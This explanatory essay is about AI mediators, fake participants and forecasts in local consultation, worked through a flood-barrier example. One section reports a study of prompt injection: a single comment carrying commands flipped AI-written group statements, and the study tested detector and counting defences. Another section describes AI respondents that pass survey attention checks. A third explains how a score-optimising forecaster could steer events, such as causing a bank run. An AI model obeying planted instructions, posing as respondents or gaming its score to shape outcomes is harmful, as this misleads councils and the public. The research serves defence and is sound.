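On average, the machine's statements did not leave out minority views. The developers compared the meaning of each statement with the opinions on either side. The first statements gave each side weight in proportion to its numbers, and the revised statements gave minorities more than their share, perhaps because people who already agreed with the first statement had little to criticise. The developers also found no statistical link between a statement's bias and how members changed their minds. Members may have moved towards the majority because its reasons were better, or because the statement revealed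 which side was larger. Either way, a council that records only the final positions will see less opposition than residents had at the start, so it should also keep what they first wrote.

### Minority views that drop out

A good average does not protect any particular minority. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026), a paper on voting rules for such systems, makes this point about the Habermas Machine's results. An election can pass over a minority even when an acceptable compromise is on the ballot. Imagine five residents who rank three statements about the barrier:

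| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three homeowners | Build it now | Build it once the boatyard has a new site | Don't build it |
| Two boatyard tenants | Build it once the boatyard has a new site | Don't build it | Build it now |

"Build it now" beats each of the other statements by three votes to two. So it wins under the Schulze method, the voting rule in the trials, which always elects a candidate that beats every other one head to head. But it is the tenants' last choice, while everyone ranks the compromise first or second. A rule that gives two points for a first place and one for a second would choose the compromise by seven points to six. Choosing the voting rule is therefore a political decision, which the council should make openly instead of accepting the software's default.

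The ballots can also be wrong, because the reward model only predicts them. In a vote of three to two, one wrongly predicted ballot can change the winner. Tessler and colleagues warn that language models may be less accurate about people who write in non-standard English, and that people over 65 were underrepresented in the machine's training sample. The machine performed equally well with a demographically representative sample, but it could still be less accurate for some subgroups.

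Many councils will use a plain summariser with no ballots. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested 18 models on summarising opinions in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* They collected 3,000 written opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten questions about policy, technology and social media. Another 4,500 people wrote their own opinions and then rated AI summaries, partly on how well each one represented their view. The researchers trained a small model to imitate these ratings and used it to score summaries from all 18 models between 0 and 1.

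To study minority views, the researchers gathered 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked people whether their view differed from that of most Americans. Every model represented people who said yes less well than it represented the rest. The gap reached 0.08 on the question about tariffs and was about 0.02 on the question about how AI had changed people's lives. Given how the researchers scaled the scores, 0.08 is roughly 0.6 of a point on the raters' five-point scale. For comparison, the best and worst of the 18 models differed by 0.07 in overall quality.

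These gaps are rough estimates. The scoring model's results correlated with human ratings at only about 0.48, though the best general-purpose model reached just 0.20. People can also be wrong about whether they are in a minority. Giving a rare view little space in a short summary may be proportionate, but the council still needs to know if eight tenants out of several thousand respondents explain that the barrier would block the only slipway.

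The summaries improved as the number of comments rose from 10 to about 100, then levelled off, so adding more comments did not solve the problem. The original study also warned that comment order affected the summaries, but a revised version tested this and found no consistent effect. Officers' time is therefore better spent checking for missing minorities than shuffling the comments.

One way to handle thousands of people is to mediate in stages. Tessler and colleagues imagine 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten. The mediator writes a statement for each table, combines the statements of ten tables at a time, and then combines the ten results. Residents can inspect the text at every stage, which makes the process easier to check. But whether an objection gets past the first stage could depend on where people sit. If 100 residents share an objection and sit one to a table, each is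 outnumbered nine to one, and the objection may be left out of all 100 statements. It would probably reach the final stage if the same residents filled ten tables together.

### Vague statements can win

A mediator that looks for the most widely approved statement may find one that commits nobody to anything. Suppose four of ten residents want the barrier, three want to raise the old wall, and three want to restore the flood plain. The mediator also offers a fourth statement, that the council should protect homes at a fair cost. Each resident ranks their own plan first and the vague statement second.

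The vague statement beats the barrier six votes to four and each of the other plans seven to three, so it wins the election although it is nobody's first choice. It also accurately describes what the group thinks, since all ten residents agree with it. The harm comes if officers later quote it as support for the barrier.

In the trials, participants rated the machine's statements as more informative than those of human mediators, so people evidently don't always prefer bland statements. But those groups had at most five members, and Tessler and colleagues accept that optimising for endorsement in large groups "might lead to short, bland statements that say little of substance". The risk probably grows with the number of competing plans, because each specific plan then has fewer supporters and more opponents. Officers can test for it by checking whether the statement rules out any of the available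 plans, since a statement that rules out none can't help the council choose between them.

Invented agreement is also harder to detect in large groups. Five residents can read one another's paragraphs and notice if the mediator's statement includes a point that none of them made. Nobody is likely to check a statement against 1,000 paragraphs by hand, so the group could miss an opinion that the mediator invented.

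### Small tilts that add up

An AI mediator can also cover every view and still lean slightly to one side each time it rewords something. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, measured this lean in nine language models. They gave the models people's posts and arguments on 13 contested topics and had the models improve or draft posts while preserving the author's voice and meaning. Text classifiers scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) before and after the rewording. The main analysis left out rewrites that switched sides, which an author would probably reject.

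The models still shifted opinions in consistent directions. In one of the two collections, for instance, Google's Gemma 3 made posts more favourable on every topic except atheism, where it made them less favourable. Models from different companies shifted opinions in largely similar ways, so adding a mediator from a second company may not correct the first one's bias. The opinions a model gives when asked are a poor guide to how it shifts posts, because the two correlated only moderately (0.41) and went in opposite directions on atheism.

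To study what happens when people keep communicating through such a system, Tsirtsis and colleagues used a standard model of opinion change. After each exchange, a person's view is a weighted average of their initial view and what other people appear to think:

new view = λ × initial view + (1 − λ) × what others appear to think

Let people give a weight of 0.2 to their initial view (λ) and 0.8 to what they hear. Measure opinion on a 100-point scale, and let the AI add 1 point in favour of the barrier to every message. After the first exchange, the average view has shifted by 0.8 points. In the second exchange, people hear views that have already shifted by 0.8, plus a new tilt of 1 point, so the total shift becomes 0.8 × 1.8, or about 1.4 points. After ten exchanges it is 3.6. It stops growing when one more exchange leaves it unchanged:

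shift = 0.8 × (shift + 1), so shift = 0.8/0.2 = 4 points

This calculation assumes that the tilt stays the same however far opinion has moved. In the researchers' main equations, the AI instead pulls every message towards a fixed neutral point. What people hear is then m times the speaker's real view plus (1 − m) times the neutral point, and the tilt shrinks as opinion approaches that point. If everyone has the same λ and exerts as much influence as they receive, the final shift is

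initial tilt × (1 − λ) / [λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)]

With an average initial view of 40, a neutral point of 50 and m = 0.9, the AI starts with a tilt of 1 point and the group ends up 2.9 points from where it would have been. People shift less the more weight they give their initial view, and those who give it more than half the weight shift by less than the initial tilt.

The researchers also simulated opinion change on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, with tilts estimated from Gemma 3's actual edits. When 60% of users had the AI edit their posts, the simulated users' average opinion on abortion shifted by up to 8.9 times the AI's average one-off tilt. The simulation left out influences from outside the network, such as newspapers and personal experience. In the simple example above, a flood panel with two rounds of mediation would shift by only about 1.4 points. Build-up is a greater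 danger on a permanent council forum where the same AI rewords residents' posts for years.

An operator's instructions can bias a mediator too. Tsirtsis and colleagues examined a feature on X in which the chatbot Grok explains users' posts. They used 39 posts that supported abortion rights and 39 that opposed abortion. Grok's explanations supported the author's stance about 24 percentage points more often when the author opposed abortion. When the researchers removed one guideline, which asked for insights "challenging mainstream narratives", the difference was no longer statistically significant. The sample was small and another AI classified the explanations, but the result is a good reason for a council to ask for its mediator's full instructions. Outsiders may also try to bias a mediator on purpose, which calls for different defences.

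### Whether agreement is the right goal

Some critics would object to the Habermas Machine even if its statements were complete, specific and balanced. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that its design overemphasises agreement, limits participation to a private exchange with software, and leaves people with little to do except write and rate opinions. In *Computation and Deliberation*, an essay in the computing magazine CACM, the technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra adds that people often discover the values behind a disagreement through friction with each other. A homeowner whose kitchen has flooded twice and a tenant about to lose a workshop might come to respect each other if they met. The trials measured agreement and approval but not whether members' attitudes towards one another changed. Sætra also worries that people will examine a statement less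 closely if they believe its author is neutral.

Tessler and colleagues reply that common ground doesn't have to be a shared position. A statement can record that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, which gives the council an agenda for a vote or negotiation. The machine's output is also only a proposal, which members can criticise and reject. In surveys after the trials, participants usually felt they had influenced the outcome and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. Private participation may help people be candid, because nobody in the room can judge them, but the developers accept that it does little to build trust and empathy, and that a policy may fail without trust between the people it affects.

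This reply shows that a mediator can report conflict, but not that the Habermas Machine will tend to do so. Its reward model predicts approval, so a statement that names the dispute over the boatyard won't automatically score higher than a smoother one that avoids it. A council would have to ask explicitly for the disagreement to be reported.

Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue for using AI in public deliberation, but they distinguish between discovering consensus and generating it. A tool discovers consensus when it searches people's own comments for ones that opposing groups, such as homeowners and tenants, both support. It generates consensus when it writes a new statement, which they think risks replacing deliberation. The Habermas Machine generates consensus, so by their standard it carries this risk. In one session on compulsory voting, its winning statement proposed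 that the government encourage turnout without coercion, which no member had suggested. This may have been a good compromise, and a tool that only searches existing comments could not have found it. But a minister who read the statement would reasonably assume that the idea came from the public.

Enríquez and colleagues also point out that citizens' assemblies usually have 50 to 200 members, while everyone else gets a comment form and little real exchange with other people. For most residents, the alternative to an AI mediator is therefore a form that few people will read closely. This is a strong argument for using AI in a consultation with thousands of respondents, but the critics have the better case for a panel of 40 people who can meet in the town hall.

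The dispute also depends on what the council needs. Agreement is a sensible measure of success if residents and the boatyard must sign a joint text. But if the council wants to learn whether residents support the barrier, it needs to know how much they disagree and why, and a mediator that reduces disagreement before reporting it may remove that information.

### Human facilitators omit and tilt too

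People who summarise meetings also forget some speakers, favour fluent ones and choose loaded words. The human reviewers in the British government's test of Consult often disagreed with each other. A council that rejects an AI mediator because it is imperfect may therefore get a worse summary from a human officer.

Human facilitation still has two advantages. Residents can interrupt a facilitator who misquotes them, whereas an AI mediator that returns a finished text may give them no way to object. Different facilitators also tend to make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. Suppose 100 tables each have their own facilitator, and each facilitator independently tilts the result, typically by 5 points in either direction. The average tilt across all the tables is then only about half a point (5/√100). If one AI mediator serves every table and always tilts by 1 point the same way, it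 distorts the overall result twice as much, even though it is fairer than the typical facilitator at each table. This second advantage disappears if the facilitators share a bias, for example because they all work for the department that wants the barrier.

Using an AI mediator can also affect who takes part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. If those people stay away, even a perfect summary of the participants' views would misrepresent the city's. As a compromise, Tessler and colleagues suggest that a human facilitator could use the AI to draft statements, then edit them before the group sees them. This gives residents a person they can take objections to, although the facilitator may anchor on the draft, much as councillors anchor on an AI forecast.

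### Traceable summaries and minority reports

A traceable summary links each of its claims to the comments behind it. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) proposes software that divides a statement into clauses and finds the comments closest in meaning to each one. The software then removes a comment, regenerates the clause and checks whether the wording changes. This test gives better evidence of a comment's influence than similarity alone. Residents can ask what their comments affected, and councillors can ask why a clause is there.

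These links can expose an invented opinion, because its clause will have no convincing source. They are less useful for catching omissions, since every clause in a summary can have a source even if the summary leaves out the tenants' objection. Zaghouani's design therefore also groups similar comments and flags any group that the statement covers poorly. In one hypothetical example, 12 of 200 people ask for vehicles that wheelchair users can board, but the draft mentions only "inclusive design". Their group gets a coverage score of 0.52, below the suggested minimum of 0.7, and one of its members challenges the clause and chooses a better version.

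People need to check coverage scores, because texts on the same subject can score as similar even when they make different points, as Schaeffer and colleagues found with AI answers. A draft that mentions "support for riverside businesses" might pass a threshold of 0.7 even if it leaves out the boatyard's closure. The people who raised an objection are the best judges of whether a summary includes it, so officers should show them the draft before it goes to the council.

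Zaghouani estimates that the software would cost only $8 in computing charges for 500 participants and $800 for 50,000, but that facilitators' review time would rise from half an hour to more than a day. These are projections for an untested system. Tracing also threatens privacy. If only eight people rent space at the boatyard, a link to an anonymous comment may let their landlord identify its author, and tenants who expect this may not write candidly.

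Minority reports are simpler. Residents who reject the group's statement write a short one of their own, and the council receives both, with the number of people who support each. Because the dissenters choose the words, the mediator can't soften their objection. Without the numbers, two texts of equal length might suggest an even split. In the more limited version in Zaghouani's design, each statement must include at least one minority critique and a line identifying any unresolved conflict. This is easier to read than many separate reports, but the AI still words the dissent.

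Neither remedy would reliably reveal a slight bias, because a summary can cite every comment and include every dissent while still describing one side a little more warmly. Officers could test for this before the consultation by giving the mediator invented comments that are evenly split over the barrier, then the same comments with the two sides' positions reversed. If both summaries favour the barrier, the bias comes from the mediator.

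## Fake participants and planted instructions

A mediator with no bias of its own can still mislead the council if some of the comments it reads are fraudulent. An attacker might submit hundreds of comments in the names of invented residents, or of real ones who never agreed to take part, or might submit one comment containing instructions to the AI. False names can distort any count of opinions, even one that officers make by hand, but planted instructions work only if a language model reads the comments.

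### How many false voices it takes

Suppose 1,000 residents answer an online consultation, with 600 in favour of the barrier and 400 against. An opponent who adds 201 false objections produces a majority of 601 to 600 against. Reversing a result takes one more false entry than the size of the lead, so close results need the fewest false entries to reverse. If the residents had split 520 to 480, 41 would have been enough.

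When a consultation asks for an amount, officers can protect the result against a few wild answers by reporting the median, the middle answer when all the answers are in order. Suppose the council asks what each household would pay towards the barrier every year, and the 1,000 answers follow a bell curve centred on £50 with a standard deviation of £20. A single false answer of £100,000 raises the average to about £150. The median depends only on the order of the answers, so even ten such answers raise it by only about 25p.

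The median gives much less protection against a large number of fake participants. Adding 201 false high answers moves it up to what was the 60th percentile, or about £55. With 1,001, the attacker controls more than half the list and can set the median at any figure. On a yes-or-no question, the median is no safer than a vote, because if 0 stands for support and 1 for opposition, the median is the majority's answer. The same 201 false entries change it from 0 to 1.

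### The Southern California air rules

In June 2025 the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, voted on rules that would have put fees on gas furnaces and water heaters and set rising sales targets for electric ones. The district estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 premature deaths. The board received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules, compared with fewer than ten comments on most agenda items, and rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5.

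GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a Los Angeles Times investigation from February 2026, traced the comments to CiviClick, a company that advertises itself as an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. He is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. He did not answer the newspaper's questions about who paid for the campaign.

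According to Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, the district's staff had become suspicious and contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Only five replied. Two confirmed they had sent a comment, and three knew nothing about it. Staff also found several messages sent from one CiviClick address under different names. Another message thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule that the district itself had written.

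CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the company gathered the messages by contacting over half a million people in the region from its database. He later denied using AI in this campaign, but confirmed that the company offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. Klink said CiviClick had informed residents about the cost of the rules and made it easy for them to contact the board, and pointed out that almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups had opposed the rules.

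In March 2026, 22 state and local elected officials asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate, according to a press release from the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules (*California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign*, 2026). No formal investigation had begun when Takemura reported on the case that month. As of June, the district had not concluded that AI wrote the comments, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*.

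Nobody knows how many of the comments were unauthorised. Three of the five replies were denials, but five replies are too few for a reliable estimate. Even if they came from a random sample of the people named on the comments, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 95%, or roughly 3,000 to 19,000 comments. The sample probably wasn't random either, because people who find their name on a letter they never wrote have more reason to reply than people who clicked a button months earlier.

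It is also unclear whether the comments decided the vote. People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board, and Klink said in a sponsored article that the platform "made the ultimate difference". But Klink had a reputation to promote, and the board was under other pressure. A federal prosecutor had threatened a legal challenge, a court had struck down a gas ban in Berkeley, and many of the roughly 250 people who joined the meeting were worried about costs. The rules would have passed if two of the seven opponents had voted for them, but there is no direct evidence that the emails changed two votes.

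People now describe the case with more certainty than the evidence supports. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), an analysis of a bill that the affair helped to inspire, quotes a coalition of Californian local governments as writing that a consultant "used AI tools to generate" the emails. Clevinger denies this, and the district had not established it. But who or what wrote the emails hardly matters for counting opinions, because if three people never agreed to send a comment, the board heard three objections too many either way.

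Similar complaints have come from elsewhere. In North Carolina, two county commissioners answered emails supporting a gas pipeline, then learned that the constituents named as senders had not sent them. SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) reports that seemingly fake comments against renewable energy have reached officials in several American communities.

A software firm that uses AI sent at least 85 letters opposing San Francisco Bay Area rules to phase out gas water heaters. The Bay Area Council, a business-backed advocacy group, paid for the letters. At least ten of the people named on such emails told the San Francisco Chronicle they had not sent them. After the letters arrived, the regulators' staff recommended delaying the rules by a year. The oil company Chevron gave the council about $150,000 during the same period, according to *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay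 Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026), though neither organisation explained what the money was for. An attacker may need far fewer than 20,000 messages, because 85 could look like a public outcry on an issue that normally draws a handful of letters.

### AI respondents in online surveys

A council might trust a survey more than an open inbox because surveys often contain attention checks. These are questions that a careless person or a simple bot tends to get wrong, such as an instruction to pick a particular answer. In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025), the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI respondent that passed such checks 99.8% of the time in 6,000 trials. It kept to an invented identity, remembered its earlier answers, and matched its writing style to that identity's education.

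Westwood also calculated that between 10 and 52 false responses would have reversed the predicted winner in seven national polls before the 2024 American presidential election. The arithmetic is the same as for the barrier vote. In a poll of 1,500 people that splits 51% to 49%, the lead is 30 people, so adding 31 false responses for the trailing candidate reverses it.

Westwood put the cost of a false response at about five cents, so imperfect detection is a weak deterrent. If the council's software rejected nine out of ten false entries, an attacker who needed 201 to be accepted would have to submit about 2,010, at a cost of roughly $100.

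The study showed what an AI respondent can do, but not how many are already answering surveys. The danger is greatest for surveys that anyone can join, or that recruit people who are paid to take many surveys. Surveys that send invitations by post to names drawn from an address register are much harder to infiltrate in bulk, though an invited person could still get an AI to fill in the form.

### One comment that changes the whole statement

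Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input so that the model treats it as an instruction. A resident's comment on the barrier might contain a command to the summariser among ordinary objections. The model receives the council's instructions and the residents' comments as text in the same input and can fail to tell them apart, in which case one comment could have the same effect as 201 false ones.

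Gudiño-Rosero and colleagues tested this with real opinions from the Habermas Machine's British trials, as described in Gudiño-Rosero's Toulouse doctoral thesis, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026). They took 62 yes-or-no policy questions, each with written opinions from a group of about five people, and asked seven language models to write group statements. They then replaced one person's opinion with an attack and asked for the statement again. A separate program classified each statement as for the proposal, against it or ambiguous. The main measure was how often the attack changed that classification.

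Closely divided groups were the most vulnerable. When an attack pushed for a proposal, 79% of the ambiguous statements and 58% of the opposing ones changed to support it. Attacks against a proposal were less successful but followed the same pattern, turning 49% of the ambiguous statements and 35% of the favourable ones into opposition. A close split therefore makes planted instructions more effective, and it also reduces the number of fake participants an attacker needs.

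Attacks phrased as commands worked better than emotional appeals or invented statistics. This suggests that the models were treating the text as instructions more than as arguments, so telling a mediator to be sceptical of weak arguments may not help much. With nearly every model, attacks pushing positions from the manifestos of right-wing unionist parties also succeeded more often than attacks pushing positions from the manifestos of left-wing parties that the researchers classed as pro-independence.

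These figures probably overstate the effect of the planted instructions. Each attack also removed a real opinion, which can matter in a group of five. In addition, the researchers kept only cases where the model's first statement matched the majority view. Some of those matches would have been lucky, so a second attempt would sometimes have failed to match even without an attack.

It is also unclear how the results apply to a large consultation. A single attack made up about a fifth of the opinions in these groups, but in the river city it would be one comment among several thousand. The risk may persist, because an instruction's effect doesn't depend on its share of the text the way an argument's might, but this experiment can't show to what extent.

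### What the technical defences achieved

Gudiño-Rosero and colleagues added three defences in turn to one of the models, an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama. The first was a detector that deleted suspicious comments. The second reduced each remaining opinion to a position and a short list of reasons, so the mediator never saw the original wording. The third trained the mediator to count the positions explicitly before writing the statement.

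| Defences in use | Statements that changed position under attack |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| Detector | 47.7% |
| Detector and simplified opinions | 41.6% |
| Detector, simplified opinions and training to count | 20.2% |

The detector caught 99.3% of the attacks and deleted no genuine opinions, yet almost half of the statements still changed. The small model was probably bad at working out what the remaining members thought, since the missed attacks were too few to cause so many failures. That would also explain why training it to count helped most. A council that tested only its detector would have missed most of the problem.

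The full set of defences also changed about 15% of statements when nobody had attacked. If all of those changes were errors and the other rates stayed the same, the defences would prevent more errors than they caused only if attackers targeted more than about 28% of groups. Some of the changes may have been corrections, which would lower that threshold. Still, a council that rarely faces attacks could make its summaries less accurate by adding such defences. Simplifying the opinions also removes detail, so the lock-keeper's account of exactly how the gate jams might be reduced to "concerned about maintenance".

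The seven models were mostly small, and the researchers tested the defences on only one of them. The strongest current models may be better at ignoring planted instructions and will almost certainly be better at counting five opinions, so these failure rates may not apply to them. But some councils may prefer to run a small model on their own computers to keep residents' comments private, and the results are more relevant to them. The experiment also used only human-readable attacks that followed known patterns. Gudiño-Rosero points out that attackers can study any published detector and write something it misses.

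A simpler precaution is to count responses without the language model. The consultation form can ask each resident to tick "for", "against" or "undecided", and ordinary software can add up the ticks. A planted instruction might still distort the written summary, but it couldn't change the totals, and officers would notice if the summary described strong support for a plan that most residents had ticked "against". This precaution doesn't stop fake residents from distorting the totals, because they can tick boxes too.

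### Checking who is taking part

California responded to the air district affair with SB 1159, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026. Under the law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), AI systems no longer count as "persons" or "members of the public" in the state's main laws on public participation. The law also bans anyone from knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person contacted a government agency. Residents may still use AI to help with their own comments, as long as they don't send far more of them than a person ordinarily would.

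That exception matters because AI can help people with disabilities and others who struggle to write formal letters, as the Assembly committee noted. In Britain, a service called Objector scans planning applications for grounds to object and drafts a letter for the resident. The extra letters may burden a council, but residents who choose to send them are genuine objectors.

But the ban covers only impersonation that involves AI. If Clevinger's denial is accurate, the ban would not have applied to the South Coast comments even if thousands of them were forged, though other laws might have. The law also lets agencies use the detection tools that AI companies must provide under an earlier California act, but the committee says those tools are for audio, images and video, and the disputed comments were emails. Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed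 the bill, arguing that it put up barriers to participation without doing much about fraud.

Identity checks address the fraud more directly, and the air district is considering a system that would require human verification for every comment. Kelly Hickler, a planner who helped write a guide to online commenting, suggests a lighter check, such as asking for a postcode, because people may not comment if they fear that a more detailed form will leak their data. But a campaign with a database of real residents may already have their postcodes. The three people who disowned their comments were real, so all three forgeries would have passed a check that only confirmed the named person existed.

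The council would need to confirm that each person agreed to the comment as soon as it arrived. The South Coast district asked 172 people afterwards, and only 5 replied, 2 of whom confirmed their comments. Discarding every unconfirmed comment would have removed about 99% of that sample, including comments from any genuine residents who missed the email. A confirmation link sent immediately would lose fewer people, although an attacker who controls many email accounts could click the links.

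Requiring official identity documents would stop more fraud, but it would exclude people who have none and discourage people with something to fear. For example, a boatyard tenant who objects to the barrier may not want the landlord to find out. Nader Afzalan, a planning researcher quoted in Planning Magazine, suggests letting people comment anonymously after someone verifies their identity. The tenant could then object without the landlord knowing, but would have to trust whoever holds the list of names.

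### Random selection

A council can avoid most fake participants by choosing who takes part. If officers draw names at random from the electoral register and write to those addresses, an attacker can't add 201 people to the sample. A random sample of 400 would also measure support for the barrier to within about five percentage points, precise enough to distinguish 60% from 40%. The estimate is this accurate only if the people who accept resemble those who decline, and they often differ.

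Sampling leaves nearly all residents without a say. In a city of 100,000 adults, a sample of 400 has only about a 3% chance of including any of the eight boatyard tenants, so the council might never hear that the barrier would block the slipway. The register also omits some residents. Sampling intrudes less on privacy than checking everyone's identity, since the council needs to verify only 400 people.

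Random selection doesn't guarantee that the selected people write their own answers, and any of them could plant an instruction in a written comment. Meeting in person makes it much harder for people to have an AI take part in their place. But as Hickler points out, online participation opened consultations to people with caring duties, shift work, disabilities or limited mobility, and a council that returned to evening meetings in the town hall would lose some of them.

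### Counting arguments instead of messages

Officers can also treat a consultation as a search for reasons and ignore how many people sent each one. If 20,000 emails say that electric heaters cost too much, the board considers that objection once, checks the figures and weighs it against the estimated deaths, so an attacker gains nothing by sending extra copies. This approach also protects privacy best, because the council can judge whether the barrier would block a slipway without knowing who pointed it out.

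But officers who ignore numbers lose information that the council may need. The cost of new wiring is a more serious objection if it affects 10,000 households than if it affects ten, and these officers can't tell which is true. People who took the trouble to write may reasonably feel discounted. The method also favours people who can turn a grievance into a clear argument, though AI writing help may reduce that advantage.

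It also doesn't end the flooding, because an attacker can ask a language model for 500 different objections instead of 500 copies of one. Some will be plausible but false, and officers will have to spend time checking them. If they give that job to an AI summariser, they are again exposed to planted instructions.

Open comments and random samples partly make up for each other's weaknesses. The eight tenants can use the open consultation to make their claim about the slipway, and officers can check it against the barrier's plans. The officers can then present the claim to the 400 sampled residents and ask whether it changes their view, which gives the council a count that hundreds of invented objectors can't inflate.

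## Forecasts that change events and markets that can be moved

An accurate forecasting system with honest inputs can still do harm, because people may react to its forecast in ways that change the event. For instance, a warning that a bank may fail can lead customers to withdraw their money, which may be enough to make it fail. A forecast is self-affecting if publishing it changes the chance of the event it is about. Such forecasts can also do good, as when a flood warning leads residents to get sandbags. The forecaster's accuracy score is therefore a poor guide to whether publishing the forecast helped.

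### A calibrated forecast of a bank run

Suppose a sound local bank has a 2% chance of a run this month if nobody publishes a forecast. A well-known AI forecasting system then publishes a probability f, and nervous customers react in proportion to it:

true chance = 0.02 + 0.9f

If the system publishes 2%, the true chance rises to 3.8%. If its operators notice and publish 3.8%, the chance rises to 5.4%. The published forecast f matches the true chance only when f = 0.02 + 0.9f, which gives f = 0.02/0.1 = 20%. Each correction closes a tenth of the remaining gap between the forecast and 20%.

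So 20% is the only calibrated forecast. If the system gave that forecast for 100 such banks, about 20 would have runs, and anyone reviewing its record would find nothing wrong. But without the forecasts, only about two would have had runs.

Now suppose that homes on a riverside street have a 30% chance of flooding if nobody warns the residents, and that each percentage point in the published forecast leads them to take precautions that cut the risk by half a point. If the forecast is f, the true chance is 0.3 − 0.5f, and the only calibrated forecast is again 20%. This forecast prevents a third of the floods, whereas the one in the first example made the event ten times as likely. Both systems still have an expected Brier score of 0.16, because both publish 20% and both events happen 20% of the time.

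If people's reaction to a forecast changes sharply at some threshold, more than one forecast can be calibrated. Suppose a bank's customers ignore any forecast risk of a run up to 10%, which leaves the actual risk at 2%, but panic at anything higher, which raises it to 60%. Forecasts of 2% and 60% would then both come true at the stated rate, and a forecaster judged only on calibration would have no reason to choose the harmless forecast of 2%.

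### Performative prediction

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate public forecasts of the economy were generally impossible, because people would react to them. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that if people's reactions change smoothly with the forecast, there is a forecast that remains accurate after people react to it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, explain that the argument requires only continuity. A graph of the true chance against the published one can't start below 0% or end above 100%, so if it has no breaks, it must somewhere meet the diagonal where the two are equal.

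Computer scientists now study the problem as performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the field's aim as finding methods that predict well under the conditions their own predictions create. Perdomo (2025) proved in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a forecaster can always find calibrated forecasts efficiently from data, even when people react abruptly to the forecasts, provided the forecaster may choose between forecasts at random. Abrupt reactions are common. Some schools, for example, give extra help to every student whose predicted chance of success falls below a fixed cut-off.

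Perdomo also showed how little such a forecast may be worth. Suppose an event's true chance is always one percentage point higher than any forecast of up to 50%, and one point lower than any forecast above 50%, so no single forecast is exactly right. A forecaster who switches at random between 50% and just above 50% is almost perfectly calibrated, but has an expected Brier score of about 0.25, the worst possible in this example. Publishing 0% or 100% would score 0.01, because the event would match the forecast 99% of the time.

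A forecaster can therefore score better by steering events than by publishing a calibrated forecast, which is dangerous if the score is its only goal. In the bank example, the calibrated 20% has an expected Brier score of 0.16, while publishing 0% scores 0.02 and publishing 100% scores 0.08. The best-scoring forecast, 0%, happens to be harmless. But a shakier bank might have an 8% risk of a run when nobody publishes a forecast, and the same reaction to forecasts. Publishing 0% would then score 0.08 and publishing 100% would score 0.02, so the best-scoring forecast would make a run almost certain.

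A system trained only on questions that had already closed could not learn to make its forecasts come true, because its answers could not affect those outcomes. The danger comes when developers keep training a system on events that followed its published forecasts, a cycle that *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes. Perdomo points out that developers can choose a score that also rewards good outcomes. The system would then no longer score better by causing a bank run, but the published number would be chosen partly for its effect on events, and customers who learned this might stop believing it.

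A forecast's effect on events depends on who sees it and what they can do about it. The examples in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) all involve money. A bank that predicts that a borrower may default charges a higher interest rate, which makes the loan harder to repay, and the property site Zillow's price estimates affect what homes sell for. A flood estimate that only five council officers read won't change anything until they act on it. A forecast that a bank may fail is best given privately to a regulator, who can arrange emergency lending before customers panic. Officers considering publication can ask for two probabilities, one if they publish and one if they don't.

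### The search for signs of a nuclear attack

A forecast can also change the evidence people collect about it. In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, made it a top priority to find signs that the United States and its allies were preparing a surprise nuclear attack. Historians call the programme RYAN, from the Russian words for nuclear missile attack. Much of what is public about it comes from the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top-secret review that the US government partly declassified in 2015.

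According to the review, the KGB had a computer model that compared Soviet with American strength. About 200 staff supplied it with data on 40,000 weighted military, political and economic factors, reportedly based on what Soviet experts thought had been decisive in the Second World War. The model set American power at 100. Its experts considered the Soviet Union safe from a first strike at 60 and dangerously inferior below 40. By 1984 the Soviet score was 45. The Politburo, the small group that ruled the country, reportedly received results every month. The Advisory Board suspected that the model appealed to its members because almost all had trained as engineers. But the Board could not establish how far the model influenced them, and found no evidence that they tied any military plan to it.

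The reports from KGB offices abroad show more clearly how a forecast can shape the evidence for it. Moscow told the offices to watch for everything from NATO war plans to unusual movements of gold, jewellery and rare paintings. From February 1983, offices in NATO countries had to report every two weeks even if they had found nothing new. In London, none of the political officers working on these reports believed that an attack was close, and two of them told their chief that Moscow was mistaken. They also thought their office might be partly to blame for the mistake, because it had sent alarming reports to satisfy Moscow's demands.

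So the leaders' fear produced reports that seemed to confirm it. If offices would send a report whether or not an attack was coming, the report is not evidence of an attack, even if many offices send one.

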